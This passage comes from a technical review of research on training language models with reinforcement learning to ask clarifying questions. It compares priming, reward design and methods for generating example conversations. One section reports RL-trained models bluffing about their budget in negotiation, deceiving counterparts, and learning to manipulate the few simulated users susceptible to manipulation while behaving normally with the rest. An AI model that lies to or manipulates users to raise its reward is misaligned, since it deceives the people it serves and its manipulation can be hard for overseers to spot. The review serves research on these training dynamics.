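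Cook and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label each of the primed model's turns on the split problems from Lost-in-Conversation as an answer attempt, a clarifying question or something else. After priming and reinforcement learning, the model was more than five times as likely as the original Gemma to ask a clarifying question, and it made far fewer premature answer attempts.

The fivefold increase can't be attributed to the inserted questions alone, because it compares the primed model with the original one, and conversational training makes questions more frequent even without priming. The ratio also doesn't establish how often the model asks, since five times 1% is still only 5%. The simulated user reveals the next piece of the problem whatever the model says, so a question brings no more information than a wrong answer would, though it might still help by keeping the model from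 committing itself too early. The accuracy figures for split problems cover only models trained without priming, so they don't show whether the extra questions led to more solutions.

### Whether a question was worth the turn

The unprimed model may have started slowly because it rarely tried questions and so rarely saw them rewarded, or because it tried them and gained little. The teacher in these conversations corrects every wrong attempt, whether or not the student asks for help. A guess therefore has some chance of being right and gets a correction if it is wrong, while a question only gets a reply.

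To see how much this matters, consider the first two turns. Let *a* be the chance that the student's first attempt is right, *b* the chance that it succeeds on the second turn after a correction, and *c* the chance that it succeeds on the second turn after asking a question on the first. With the discount of 0.7, guessing earns *a* + 0.7(1 − *a*)*b* on average and asking earns 0.7*c*. Asking pays when

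$$c > \frac{a}{0.7} + (1-a)\,b$$

Without the free correction, *b* would be 0, and a question would be worth asking only if it multiplied the student's chance of success by at least 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The correction raises this threshold. If *a* is 25% and *b* is 20%, *c* has to exceed 51%, so the teacher's reply must double the student's chance of success.

On problems that the student can't solve on the first attempt, *a* is 0 and the condition becomes *c* > *b*. The discount no longer matters, because both routes take two turns. Asking is then better if the teacher's answer to a question helps more than a correction of a wrong attempt. It may well help more, since a good question shows the teacher what the student doesn't understand. But a wrong attempt also shows the teacher where the student went wrong, often in more detail.

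Cupiał and colleagues provide evidence that guessing is a strong alternative to asking questions. They had thirteen open models attempt Omni-MATH problems up to ten times, stopping when a checker accepted the answer. The models solved about 23% of the problems on the first attempt. Further attempts without feedback added 20.7 points, while further attempts with feedback from the best available teacher for each model added 36.9. A model could therefore get more than half of the improvement just by trying again. Across four kinds of task, the first five attempts accounted for 71 to 87% of the total gain, so a model with only four turns gives up a lot by using one to ask a question.

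The teacher's private information may not help much in maths either. In a separate test with Gemma 4 models, Cupiał and colleagues varied whether the teacher could see the correct answer. On Omni-MATH, seeing it raised the students' accuracy, averaged over the ten turns, from 0.428 to 0.475. On Linguini, a set of language puzzles with unfamiliar rules to work out, it raised accuracy from 0.151 to 0.331. The earlier laptop example is probably closer to Linguini, because a good enough student can solve a maths problem alone but can't deduce a stranger's budget. Questions might therefore emerge faster in training on incomplete requests, where they are more useful, than they did with complete maths problems.

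In the two-action model, a small extra reward from asking, *D*, slows learning just as much as a low starting rate does. In the example above, if a question raises the chance of success to 55%, *D* is only 0.03, and a policy that starts at 1% takes ten times as long to reach 50% as it would if *D* were 0.3. Q-priming could help with both problems. It makes questions more common, and it may also make them better, because the student can see the answer while writing the examples.

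Still, asking questions probably increased reward. The unprimed model learned to ask more of them, which is unlikely if they lowered its reward on average. The primed model kept asking them throughout reinforcement learning. If questions had been seriously harmful, they should have become visibly less frequent, since a behaviour that appears in about half of conversations is the easiest kind for training to change. I expect the true *D* in this experiment to be positive but modest.

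Cook and colleagues did not test a teacher that stays silent until the student asks, which would separate the two explanations. If an unprimed model then quickly learned to ask, the unrequested corrections would have been the obstacle. If it still learned slowly, the low starting rate would be the more likely cause.

### How far the comparison goes

The primed model may do better partly because it has fewer mistakes to copy. In ordinary SFT on conversations, the student learns to reproduce its own side of the transcript, including the wrong attempts that came before the solution. Q-priming replaces many of those attempts with questions. A simple control would replace those questions with a stock phrase such as "Can you give me a hint?" If that worked nearly as well, the content of the questions would matter less than it seems to.

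The training was also short. If the starting model asked a question in 1% of conversations, the whole run would have contained about 160 such conversations, in about 155 of the 2,000 groups. With batches of 128 problems, the size that Yue and colleagues used, one pass through the data takes only 16 updates. In the quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues, the model that eventually reached 99.9% made no visible progress for about 40 updates. The result is good evidence that discovery is slow, but poor evidence of how well the unprimed student would eventually have done, since it might have caught up in a run several times as long.

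Cook and colleagues repeated their main comparisons on a second model, Qwen3-8B, but they report the priming experiment only for Gemma. Neither of the two related studies compares training with and without inserted questions. Klissarov and colleagues inserted no questions during training, and Cupiał and colleagues did not train their models.

### A similar comparison on tasks with users

The nearest independent evidence is *UserRL* (2025). Qian, Liu and colleagues built eight environments in which a model interacts with a simulated user, for example to plan a trip, change the user's mind or guess what the user is thinking of. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on five of these, with and without SFT beforehand. GPT-4o generated the sample conversations for SFT, playing both the assistant and the user.

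The models given SFT first started at a higher level and kept improving, while those without it levelled off early and lower. On some tasks the difference exceeded 100%. Training ran for 15 passes through the data, with eight conversations per task, up to 16 turns in each and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Too little training is therefore a less convincing explanation for the weaker results without SFT here than in the study by Cook and colleagues, which used a single pass.

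But this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of questions, because one group had SFT and the other had none, whereas both of Cook and colleagues' models had SFT and differed only in the inserted questions. Besides asking questions, GPT-4o's conversations also demonstrated how to argue, when to search, when to commit to an answer, and how to operate the tool through which the model had to send every message. The tool alone was a serious obstacle, since Qian and colleagues found that even leading commercial models did substantially worse on two existing benchmarks when they had to work through it.

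Results from one of the three held-out environments suggest that asking questions was not the main skill the models lacked. In that environment, the model can only ask the user clarifying questions. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model already scored 1.74 there, and its best trained version scored 1.81. On trip planning, where the model must decide when to ask, search or recommend something, the same training raised the score from 0.14 to 0.51.

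## Other training runs that started without examples

Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models to ask questions without first showing them example conversations, and most report large gains. But in most of these runs the researchers helped in another way, by telling the model to ask, putting asking on a short list of allowed actions, or rewarding questions directly. This help may explain why the gains seem to conflict with the slow discovery that Cook and colleagues saw in their unprimed model.

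### Prompts, action lists and rewards as help

A prompt can provide much of the benefit of examples. One instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate of asking from about 2% to about 40%. In the two-action model, starting from the higher rate would cut the time to reach 50% from 57/*D* to 1.6/*D*, a factor of about 35.

Giving the policy a list of actions has a similar effect. A policy that chooses at random among seven actions, one of which is "ask for clarification", starts with a 14% chance of asking. It needs a time of 9.4/*D*, about an eleventh of what it would need starting from 1%.

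A bonus for each question changes *D* instead, which makes *D* partly the developer's choice. If the model then asks more often, that may only show that the bonus worked, not that questions improve the result. A bonus can also only reinforce questions the model actually asks, which may be why every study below that used one also mentioned asking in the prompt or the action list.

### A household robot that can ask

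In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot on a task called Ask-to-Act. The user says something like "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table", but the home has several cups and the user wants a particular one. The robot has to find the cups and work out which one the user means. A language model that knows the answer plays the user and answers the robot's questions with only yes or no.

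The policy is the 0.5-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that reads images and text. At each step it either picks one of 116 skills, such as going to the sink or picking up an apple, or asks a question about the object's appearance, location or size. The software blocks every other output. Ramrakhya and colleagues describe no SFT before reinforcement learning. They trained a separate model by SFT on about 40,000 synthetic successful runs, but only for comparison.

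The update rule also helped in a less obvious way. A question has more tokens than the name of a skill, and an action's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a question tends to have a lower probability even when it is a sensible choice. The researchers therefore averaged the log-probability over the tokens of each action, and found that this stabilised training.

The full reward gave 10 points for completing the task, 2.5 for each subgoal, and up to 1 in total for useful questions. It subtracted 0.05 for each question beyond the necessary number and 0.01 for every step. A language model with privileged information listed in advance the sequences of questions that would identify the object, and this list determined which questions counted as useful. The researchers also trained versions with parts of the reward missing and a version that could not ask questions.

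| Training | Success in new homes | Success on new kinds of ambiguity | Questions asked per question needed, new homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 |
| Subgoal reward, none for questions | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 |
| Reward for success only | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Full reward, asking disabled | 33.7% | 22.4% | 0 |
| SFT only | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 |
| No training: random object, perfect delivery | 37.3% | 23.7% | – |

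With subgoal rewards, the robot asked almost four times as many questions as it needed, but did only about as well as a robot that couldn't ask. Including questions in the action list ensured that the robot tried them, but it never learned to ask useful ones. A good question helps several steps later, when the robot picks up an object that it might have guessed anyway, so the reward for that step is weak evidence of whether the question helped.

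The run with a reward for success alone is less informative about questions, because the robot never completed a test task. To succeed, it has to go to the right object, pick it up, go to the right piece of furniture and put the object down. A policy choosing uniformly from 117 actions would produce a particular sequence of four about once in 187 million tries, and training lasted 50 million steps. The pretrained model presumably did better than uniform choice, but evidently not by enough. Without successes, the robot received only the penalty for taking steps, which is the same for a question as for any other action.

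Even the best robot asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary. The reward encourages this because a superfluous question subtracts 0.06 while success adds 10, so asking increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points.

### Clarification as one choice among seven

*Policy optimization to align the fidelity and efficiency of reasoning agents* (Curuksu, 2024) describes experiments at Amazon Web Services with an assistant similar to Alexa. The assistant either decides which of six things the user wants, such as a pizza, a dessert or a dentist, or chooses "clarification". In the same turn, it can request one of six details, such as the time or whether the user prefers pickup or delivery. The language model only converts the user's words into a vector. A separate policy chooses from the two lists of options, so it never has to write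 a question.

Curuksu also forced the policy to explore by making some of its actions random. The random share started at 10% and fell to 1% over the first 60,000 interactions. If the random choices were uniform, the policy would have tried clarification on at least 1.4% of turns at the start, even if it never chose clarification otherwise.

The assistant earned 5 points for identifying the right intent and lost 5 for a wrong guess. It also earned 5 for a relevant request for details and lost 5 for an irrelevant one. Asking for clarification earned nothing, and the assistant lost 1 point each turn. In the first 5,000 of 30,000 simulated dialogues, it succeeded 68% of the time and needed more than four steps on average. In the last 5,000, it succeeded 99% of the time and averaged between one and two and a half steps, depending on the intent.

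Curuksu attributes the improvement to well-timed clarification, but the published results for this experiment include only success rates and dialogue lengths, not the number of clarifications. The simulated users had only five phrasings for each of the six intents. A policy that learned what those thirty phrasings meant would also have become faster and more accurate.

Some sample dialogues do show a small discovery. When the policy could not tell which of two intents the user had, it sometimes chose clarification and requested a detail needed for either one, such as pickup or delivery for a user who might want a pizza or a dessert. Curuksu didn't program this combination, but it is one of only 49 possible pairs of choices, so random exploration would come across it often.

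In another experiment, Curuksu left the weights of a Claude 3 model unchanged and added to its system prompt a running table of its reward on each of thirty requests. The model never asked for clarification at first. After ten passes it did so fairly often without having been given examples, mainly on two of the six kinds of query, where it had kept choosing the wrong tool. But a model that reads its own scores can reason that it should try something else, which is not possible under GRPO.

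### Models that were already asking

In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Tenghao Huang, Sihao Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to question users about professional writing tasks, such as writing a plan for teaching maths. They hid the recommended procedure and the required format from the model and gave both to a simulated user. The model could ask up to five questions. GPT-4o then wrote the document, and a judge model checked it against a list of requirements.

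The prompt ends by telling this model to ask its questions, so reinforcement learning did not have to teach it to ask, but it did change the content of the questions. A question received a reward of 1 if the simulated user needed at least one hidden sentence to answer it, and 0 otherwise. The documents met 65% of the requirements after this training, compared with 50% when the untrained model asked the questions. Average returns stayed near zero for the first ten updates and reached 0.7 to 0.8 by about the thirty-fifth, so rewarded questions were apparently rare at first, even though the model was asking questions throughout.

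SFT on synthetic conversations made the results slightly worse: 46% for Qwen, and 47% for GPT-4o, down from 51%. A model that had seen the hidden information wrote the conversations by imagining how someone might uncover it. The result suggests that poor examples can do harm, but it is not evidence about seeding, since the researchers did not follow the SFT with reinforcement learning.

The reward also affected the trained model's questions. For the maths plan, one of them begins "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", which is roughly what the teacher wanted help with. The simulated user can answer because it has the recommended procedure, and any answer that uses a sentence from that procedure earns full reward. A real teacher might not be able to answer. Human annotators preferred the trained model's questions to those of OpenAI's o3-mini by 62% to 20%, but Tenghao Huang and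 colleagues had told them to look for questions that would inspire a brainstorming session.

*SpeakRL*, by Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), comes closer to teaching a model when to ask. It trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with groups of eight, without prior SFT. The training prompt tells the model to think about what might be missing, decide whether a clarifying question is necessary, and put any question between special tags. One part of the reward is for using the tags correctly. The other is 1 if a judge model considers the question good, and 0 if the question is poor or there isn't one.

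The prompt lets the model decide whether to ask a question, but a reply without one can never earn more reward than a reply with a good question, even when the request is clear. This did little harm during training, because the researchers had written the 25,000 dialogues around ambiguities that required clarification. They acknowledge that the reward doesn't discourage unnecessary questions.

On simulated bookings of hotels, trains and restaurants, the success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2% and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. The shorter conversations suggest that the model was not just asking about everything. SFT on example dialogues reached only 28.8%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse conversations, reached 45.7% when the pairs differed in whether the assistant asked for clarification. Reinforcement learning without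 examples did about as well as this method, which relied on them. The reward for question quality was already moderately high at the start of training, so exploration was hardly a problem under this prompt.

### Why UserRL still needed examples

Qian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *UserRL*, calling SFT critical. SFT kept its advantage when they repeated the comparison under a second reward scheme.

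The models without SFT levelled off early even though they had plenty of other help. The system prompt describes each action and includes a hint about how to succeed at the task. In the customer-service environment, for example, the hint is to "ask clear and specific questions". In the travel environment, each question that touches on one of the user's preferences earns a reward of 0.2.

This is most likely because these models also had to learn to get through long conversations with an unfamiliar tool, whereas the *SpeakRL* model practised one reply at a time, with a separate reward for the correct format. They could learn from the prompt that questions were allowed, but not how to handle the rest of the task fluently.

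The runs below are in rough order of how much help the model had with asking. None of them had SFT first.

| Run | Starting model | Help from prompt or action list | Reward for questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenghao Huang and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | Prompt orders questions | Yes | Better questions |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Prompt says to consider asking | Yes | More successful, shorter conversations |
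| Ramrakhya and colleagues, full reward | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | Asking on action list | Yes | Useful questions, but too many |
| Qian and colleagues, without SFT | Qwen3, 4B and 8B | Prompt describes asking | In some tasks | Levelled off early |
| Curuksu, trained policy | New policy on a text encoder | One of seven choices, some at random | No | Faster and more accurate; clarifications not counted |
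| Ramrakhya and colleagues, subgoal reward | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | Asking on action list | No | Many useless questions |
| Ramrakhya and colleagues, success only | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | Asking on action list | No | No questions, no successes |

In these runs, no chat model with an ordinary prompt learned to ask questions when trained on the final result alone, so the runs are compatible with the slow discovery that Cook and colleagues observed.

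### Negotiation tactics that nobody specified

Negotiation is a better test of unaided discovery, because researchers can reward a good deal without naming any tactic. The best-known early case is *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), in which Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained neural networks to divide books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. After reinforcement learning, some of the networks feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could concede it later. However, the networks had first learned to imitate human negotiators, so they may have learned the tactic from people, and reinforcement learning may only have taught them how well it works.

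Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did without that stage. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct to buy products from a simulated seller using GRPO. If the buyer's budget is *B*, the seller's cost *C* and the final price *P*, a deal earns

$$R = \frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

No deal earns 0, and offering more than the budget or breaking the format earns −1.

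At first the model's opening offers tended to be close to its budget. Within a dozen iterations it learned to open much lower, and then so low that sellers refused and the share of successful deals fell to its minimum. From about iteration 20 it made more reasonable offers, and from 30 to 60 it lowered them again without losing deals. If the run had stopped at iteration 20, the results might have suggested that low opening offers don't work. On products it had not trained on, the model's average reward rose from 0.01 to 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4.

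The model also bluffed. In one test it had $56 to spend on a beauty product with a list price of $70. It opened at $10, moved to $25, then offered $30, saying "I can go no higher", and got the product at that price. The untrained model had opened at $50 and gone straight to $56. The reward doesn't depend on whether the buyer tells the truth about its limit, so the model gains from a bluff that lowers the price.

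It is less clear that training discovered the bluff. Liu and colleagues illustrate their output format with a buyer who has $50 and says "I can only do $35." If that example was in the model's prompt, the model did not have to invent the bluff. The paper also doesn't report how often either version of the model misstated its budget, so the transcript shows that the trained model bluffs but not how much training contributed.

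Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, provide a cleaner case, because training produced a tactic that went against the prompt. They trained four Gemma 4 models to sell contracts with seven to ten terms, without example dialogues, and rewarded them according to the value of the final contract. The prompt told the seller to start conversationally, and before training the models named a contract term in their first message in only 0.4% to 26% of negotiations, depending on the model. After 56 updates at the higher of two learning rates, the 12-billion-parameter model did so in 76.6% of negotiations and the 31-billion-parameter model in 99.7%. Their first messages covered more than six terms on average and strongly favoured the seller.

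This is ordinary amplification of a tactic the model already used sometimes. With 128 negotiations per update, even a rate of 0.4% produces such an opening about once every two updates, and 26% produces about 33 per update. The tactic became nearly universal without an example, a bonus or a suggestion in the prompt. However, Tabacof and Joglekar chose to measure these openings after seeing the results, and they caution that the openings may not have caused the higher scores.

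*SocialRL*, the method in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), trains small models with SFT before reinforcement learning. In its price-bargaining task, SFT introduced several moves that the starting model almost never made, including opening below its target price and citing outside reasons for an offer. Reinforcement learning then determined which were worth using. The larger model that Liu and colleagues trained learned to open low without SFT, probably because it could lower its opening price gradually. It already named prices, and opening at $45 instead of $50 is a small change that may earn slightly more. There are no similar intermediate steps toward asking a clarifying question.

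### Rewards that favour deception and manipulation

The same process can strengthen tactics the developer doesn't want, and these are often much more common at the start than clarifying questions. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding against each other had deception rates above 0.84 before any of them had learned from experience. Agents that already deceive this often don't have to discover the tactic, so reinforcement learning would only have to teach them when it increases reward.

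*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that, across models from several companies and agents finetuned by reinforcement learning, those that bargained more successfully also tended to deceive more. This correlation doesn't establish that deception caused the better deals. The agents' wording remained bland, and the problem was in offers beyond the point at which the other side should have walked away, so someone reading the transcripts for suspicious language could easily miss it.

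Persuasion has a similar problem. In one *UserRL* environment, the simulated user begins by strongly agreeing with a controversial statement, and the model earns a reward for each step towards strong disagreement on a seven-point scale. The user is supposed to give way only to compelling arguments and point out fallacies, but nothing checks whether the arguments are true. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model moved the user by 2.4 steps on average and the trained versions by 2.7 to 3.5. (These versions had SFT first.)

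User approval can be just as risky a reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on the reactions of simulated users. The chatbots learned to manipulate the users who responded well to manipulation, even when only 2% did, and behaved normally with the rest. A policy can therefore learn a harmful strategy for the few conversations where it raises the reward, while average behaviour looks fine. A model needs the same ability to treat users differently if it is to ask clarifying questions only where they help.

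### When a strategy appeared without examples

In all the successful runs, the starting policy already tried the strategy or something close to it. It made little difference whether those attempts came from a prompt, a menu or the model's default behavior. The sellers that Tabacof and Joglekar trained had only their default behavior to start from, and trying the strategy at an initial rate somewhere between 0.4% and 26% was enough.

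The model also had to be competent at the rest of the task for a good move to improve the result. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained closed 73% of feasible deals before training, so a lower offer soon affected its reward. The household robot rewarded only for success never delivered anything, and the *UserRL* models without SFT struggled with long conversations and an unfamiliar tool.

Frequent attempts were not enough when the reward did not distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Ramrakhya and colleagues' robot asked more questions with the subgoal reward than with the full reward, but its success rate was 55 points lower. Qian and colleagues found that training collapsed when each turn earned only its own immediate reward. In their guessing game, for instance, a question that narrows the possibilities earns nothing until the model guesses correctly.

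Some apparent failures came from the training settings. Tabacof and Joglekar's smallest seller, with 2.3 billion parameters, gained only 0.001 over its starting score in 104 updates at the lower learning rate. At three times that rate, it scored 0.036 higher after about half as many updates. At ten times the lower rate, it also beat its starting score, but most of the gain came against a buyer from the same model family as the buyers it had trained with, and 92% of its messages contained stray fragments of code.

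## Producing the example conversations

When a model almost never asks questions, a developer can first train it on conversations that contain some, so that reinforcement learning has questions to reinforce. Cook and colleagues produced such conversations by having the student replace its own wrong answers with questions. Other groups have kept the best of many conversations sampled from the model, edited questions into finished reasoning, or had a stronger model propose questions with access to what the user left unsaid. To see how these methods differ, suppose someone asks a model to "recommend a laptop" without mentioning that they want to spend less than $900, edit video and carry the machine around.

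### Keeping the model's own best conversations

The simplest source of examples is the model itself. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, sampled conversations from Mistral-7B-Instruct, kept the most useful ones and used them for SFT. They paired everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, with invented users, such as Zara, an astrophysicist who lives in the Andes and likes sailing. GPT-4 saw the user's profile and wrote an ideal answer *g*. The model in training did not see the profile, and held ten conversations with a simulated user, asking up to three questions in each. A conversation *s* about a task *t* received the score

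$$\log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s)$$

which is the log-probability that the original model assigns to the ideal answer after reading the conversation. The score is high when the user's replies make the ideal answer easier to predict. The researchers kept the best conversation of each ten, finetuned the original model on these, and then repeated the process with the finetuned model asking the questions. After two rounds, GPT-4 as a judge preferred the trained model's final answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

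Each round combined 250 requests with 50 users and used 125,000 conversations to produce 12,500 examples. The stronger model may not be necessary, since the win rate after one round was 65% with Llama 3 8B in every role and 66% when GPT-4 wrote the ideal answers.

Two variants did worse. When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model on the questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and responded to Zara's replies with more questions. The standard method therefore ends each example with an answer written by the previous version of the model. In the other variant, the examples ended with GPT-4's ideal answers, which mention details from the profile that never came up in the conversation. The model learned to make up such details, and advised Zara to practise for her interview with "your pet python, Nimbus", although she has no python. The win rate fell at first and then settled at 50%.

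Much of the benefit also came from the trained model making better use of the replies. When the original model wrote the final answers from the trained model's conversations, the win rate never exceeded 57%.

Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, applied a similar method to missing facts. They avoided handwritten examples because they are expensive and because a question's usefulness depends on who answers it and which model uses the reply. Their task, HotpotQA-FLM, takes trivia questions that require several facts and deletes one. For instance, the model has to find out when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born without the sentence that gives Terry Riley's birth date. The model asks one question, a small answering model picks the most relevant of about 40 sentences, and another model attempts the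 trivia question with that sentence added.

Toles and colleagues collected examples by having Llama 3 8B Instruct write up to 40 questions per item, at a rising temperature, until one brought back the deleted sentence. After they finetuned the model on 500 examples, its questions restored 37.2% of the accuracy lost by deleting the sentence, up from 26.9%. GPT-4o's questions restored 41.7%. Collecting the examples with only one attempt per item gave 35.3%, so the extra attempts added little.

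The filter checked whether a question retrieved the deleted sentence, not whether it improved the final answer. On 400 test items, the trained model's questions retrieved the sentence 189 times and GPT-4o's 145 times, but GPT-4o's questions improved more final answers (80 compared with 72). Selecting examples by the final answer instead brought no significant gain, possibly because that signal is noisier. The filter also did not stop the model from inventing details. For a task about whether *Dinosaur* or *McFarland, USA* came out first, the model generated a question about which Disney animated film came out in 1942.

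### Why filtering cannot supply a missing behaviour

Both studies prompted the model to ask questions. The prompt in *STaR-GATE* requires every response to be a question and includes a threat to charge the model $2,000 if it answers instead. Toles and colleagues asked the model what question would help. Because of these prompts, the filters only had to choose between questions, rather than find questions among direct answers.

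Suppose the model asks about the laptop buyer's needs in 2% of conversations, and a conversation with a question always beats one without. The best of ten conversations then contains a question with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If the finetuned model asks at that rate, a second round of filtering raises the rate to 87%. Starting from 0.1%, the rate rises to 1%, 9.5% and 63% over the first three rounds. If the model never asks, the rate stays at zero no matter how many rounds are run.

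These figures are optimistic because the training data also includes the other conversations. In the first round, 82% of the sets of ten contain no question. The filter still keeps the best conversation from each of these sets, which might be one where the model happened to guess a light, cheap laptop that can handle video. Most of the examples therefore train the model to guess.

Using the rewards more fully does not remove this limit. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, keep every conversation and weight it by its reward. They maximise

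$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}\left[ r(\tau) \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \tau_{t-1}) \right]$$

where π₀ is the model that produced the conversations, *r*(τ) is the reward for conversation τ, and *a*ₜ is the model's message at turn *t*, given the conversation up to that point. *STaR-GATE* corresponds roughly to setting *r* to 1 for the kept conversations and 0 for the rest. When rewards are not negative, the inequality *u* ≥ 1 + log *u* makes this objective, up to a constant, a lower bound on the expected reward. Maximising it therefore has a justification beyond imitation, although the bound is loose when the new policy is far from the old one.

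If the policy is flexible enough, the objective is highest when each conversation's probability is proportional to π₀(τ)*r*(τ). A conversation with zero probability under π₀ therefore stays at zero, however large its reward would be. A second version of the method standardises the rewards for each task, as GRPO does, so some weights are negative. Negative weights make poor conversations less likely, but they still don't favour any particular conversation that π₀ never produced.

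The experiments illustrate the limit, probably unintentionally. Mukherjee and colleagues sampled three conversations per task from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used GPT-4o's ratings as rewards. The version with standardised rewards had the highest accuracy in seven of twelve comparisons. On one set of science questions it scored 79.9%, against 69.9% for their implementation of *STaR-GATE*. But the simulated user followed a script, asking the model to solve a multiple-choice problem, then to explain further, then to give a final answer. The model never asks the user anything in the sample conversations, and a question could not have changed the user's next message. The gains are therefore evidence that the weighting helps, but not that the model learned to ask clarifying questions. The researchers acknowledge that the quality of the sampled conversations is critical and that they did not try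 to improve it, apart from varying the temperature.

### Inserting questions where the model is uncertain

A developer can avoid waiting for the model to ask by adding questions to text that has none. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, do this for models that reason at length before answering. They call the method Proactive Interactive Reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 first answers an open-ended question, and the researchers split its reasoning into sentence-length steps. They measure the uncertainty of a step with *n* tokens as

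$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{p_i}$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the step's *i*-th token, given the question and all the reasoning before that token. Chen and colleagues call this predictive entropy. Strictly, entropy would average over all the tokens the model might have written, while this formula uses only the ones it did write. If a step has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, its uncertainty is 0.28. With probabilities 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, it is 0.83.

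The researchers select the steps with the highest values, and GPT-4o-mini inserts a question and a simulated reply at each. In the laptop example, the model might originally have reasoned that the buyer was probably a student, and then recommended a $700 machine with a long battery life. If the step about the student is uncertain, GPT-4o-mini might insert the question "Is this for studying or for something more demanding?" and the reply "For studying." The rest of the reasoning can then stay unchanged.

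This method needs no successful conversations and no record of what real users wanted. But the user can't help with every uncertain step, since the formula gives a high value to an unusual choice of words as well as to a guess about the user. If the cut-off applies within each piece of reasoning, every request also gets some questions, however clear it is.

The inserted reply also has to agree with the final answer, which already exists. GPT-4o-mini's prompt includes that answer and requires the user's choice to match it. In the example, the buyer becomes a student rather than a video editor because DeepSeek-R1 guessed that the buyer was a student.

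Chen and colleagues made 4,000 training examples in this way and used them to finetune a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With 1,000 examples, the model produced the question-and-reply format correctly about 15% of the time, but with 4,000 it nearly always did. They then trained it further using GRPO with a simulated user, and tested it on vague versions of maths problems, coding tasks and document edits. They scored the document edits with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text.

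| Model | Math-Chat, accuracy | Code, pass rate | Documents, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.2 | 9.1 | 34.9 |
| After SFT | 9.7 | 9.1 | 24.8 |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning | 32.7 | 22.9 | 41.4 |
| Same, but without a separate user | 20.8 | 10.9 | 41.1 |

Supervised finetuning taught the model to ask questions but made it worse at maths and document editing. In one test, the user wanted the maximum of *x* − *y* "given some equation". The finetuned model asked for the equation and received it, but still treated it as unknown and tried to invent a standard one. After reinforcement learning, the model asked a similar question and used the reply to solve the problem.

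The way the researchers built the examples probably explains this. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning before GPT-4o-mini added the replies, so the reasoning after a reply never depends on it. A model that imitates these examples learns to ask, read the reply and carry on as before. SFT also trained the model to write the user's replies. Its accuracy on Math-Chat was 15.3% when it wrote those replies itself, but fell to 9.7% when a separate simulated user answered. The examples also came from general questions rather than maths, which may account for part of the drop.

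Reinforcement learning can correct this habit because a correct answer usually depends on using the reply. Without a separate user, the same training reached only 20.8% on maths, so the user's replies added about 12 points. On document editing the replies made almost no difference, so most of the gain there must have come from something else.

The drop after SFT matters less for seeding than it seems to. The examples only had to make the model ask often enough to learn through reinforcement learning what questions were useful for, and they did. Chen and colleagues report no run that skipped SFT, so it is less clear whether the examples were necessary.

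The reward also directly favoured asking questions. A correct answer earned a base score, but a correct answer after one helpful question could earn twice as much, even if the original request was clear. This may be why the trained model asked too often on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions labelled as ambiguous or clear. It asked for clarification on 49.5% of the ambiguous questions and 29.5% of the clear ones, compared with 15.4% and 4.4% for GPT-4o.

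The method is fairly cheap. Supervised fine-tuning ran on four A100 GPUs and reinforcement learning on eight. Running the models that played the user and rated the questions cost about $16 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the user and $111 with GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy on Math-Chat rose to 34.0% with GPT-4o-mini.

### Letting a stronger model propose and rank questions

In their method, DialogGRPO, Zhang and colleagues remove information from complete requests and keep a list of what they removed, so they know what the user wants. They give this list to a stronger model, GLM-5.1, which proposes several questions at each point in the conversation. They then rank the questions by their outcomes and train the policy on the ranked set.

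The conversations form a graph in which each state is the set of facts revealed so far. From every state, each proposed question leads to a simulated reply and, if the reply reveals something new, to another state. A branch ends when all the facts have been revealed, when a classifier labels the revealed facts as sufficient, or at a maximum depth. Two conversations that reveal the same facts in a different order lead to the same state, which saves a lot of computation. With five hidden facts revealed one at a time, there are 326 possible partial conversations but only 32 states. The drawback is that training includes only the shortest conversation leading to each state.

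The reward for a question that reveals something has two parts:

$$R = \alpha \min(|\Delta|,\, \delta_{\max}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(F_1^{(k)} - \lambda L_k\right)$$

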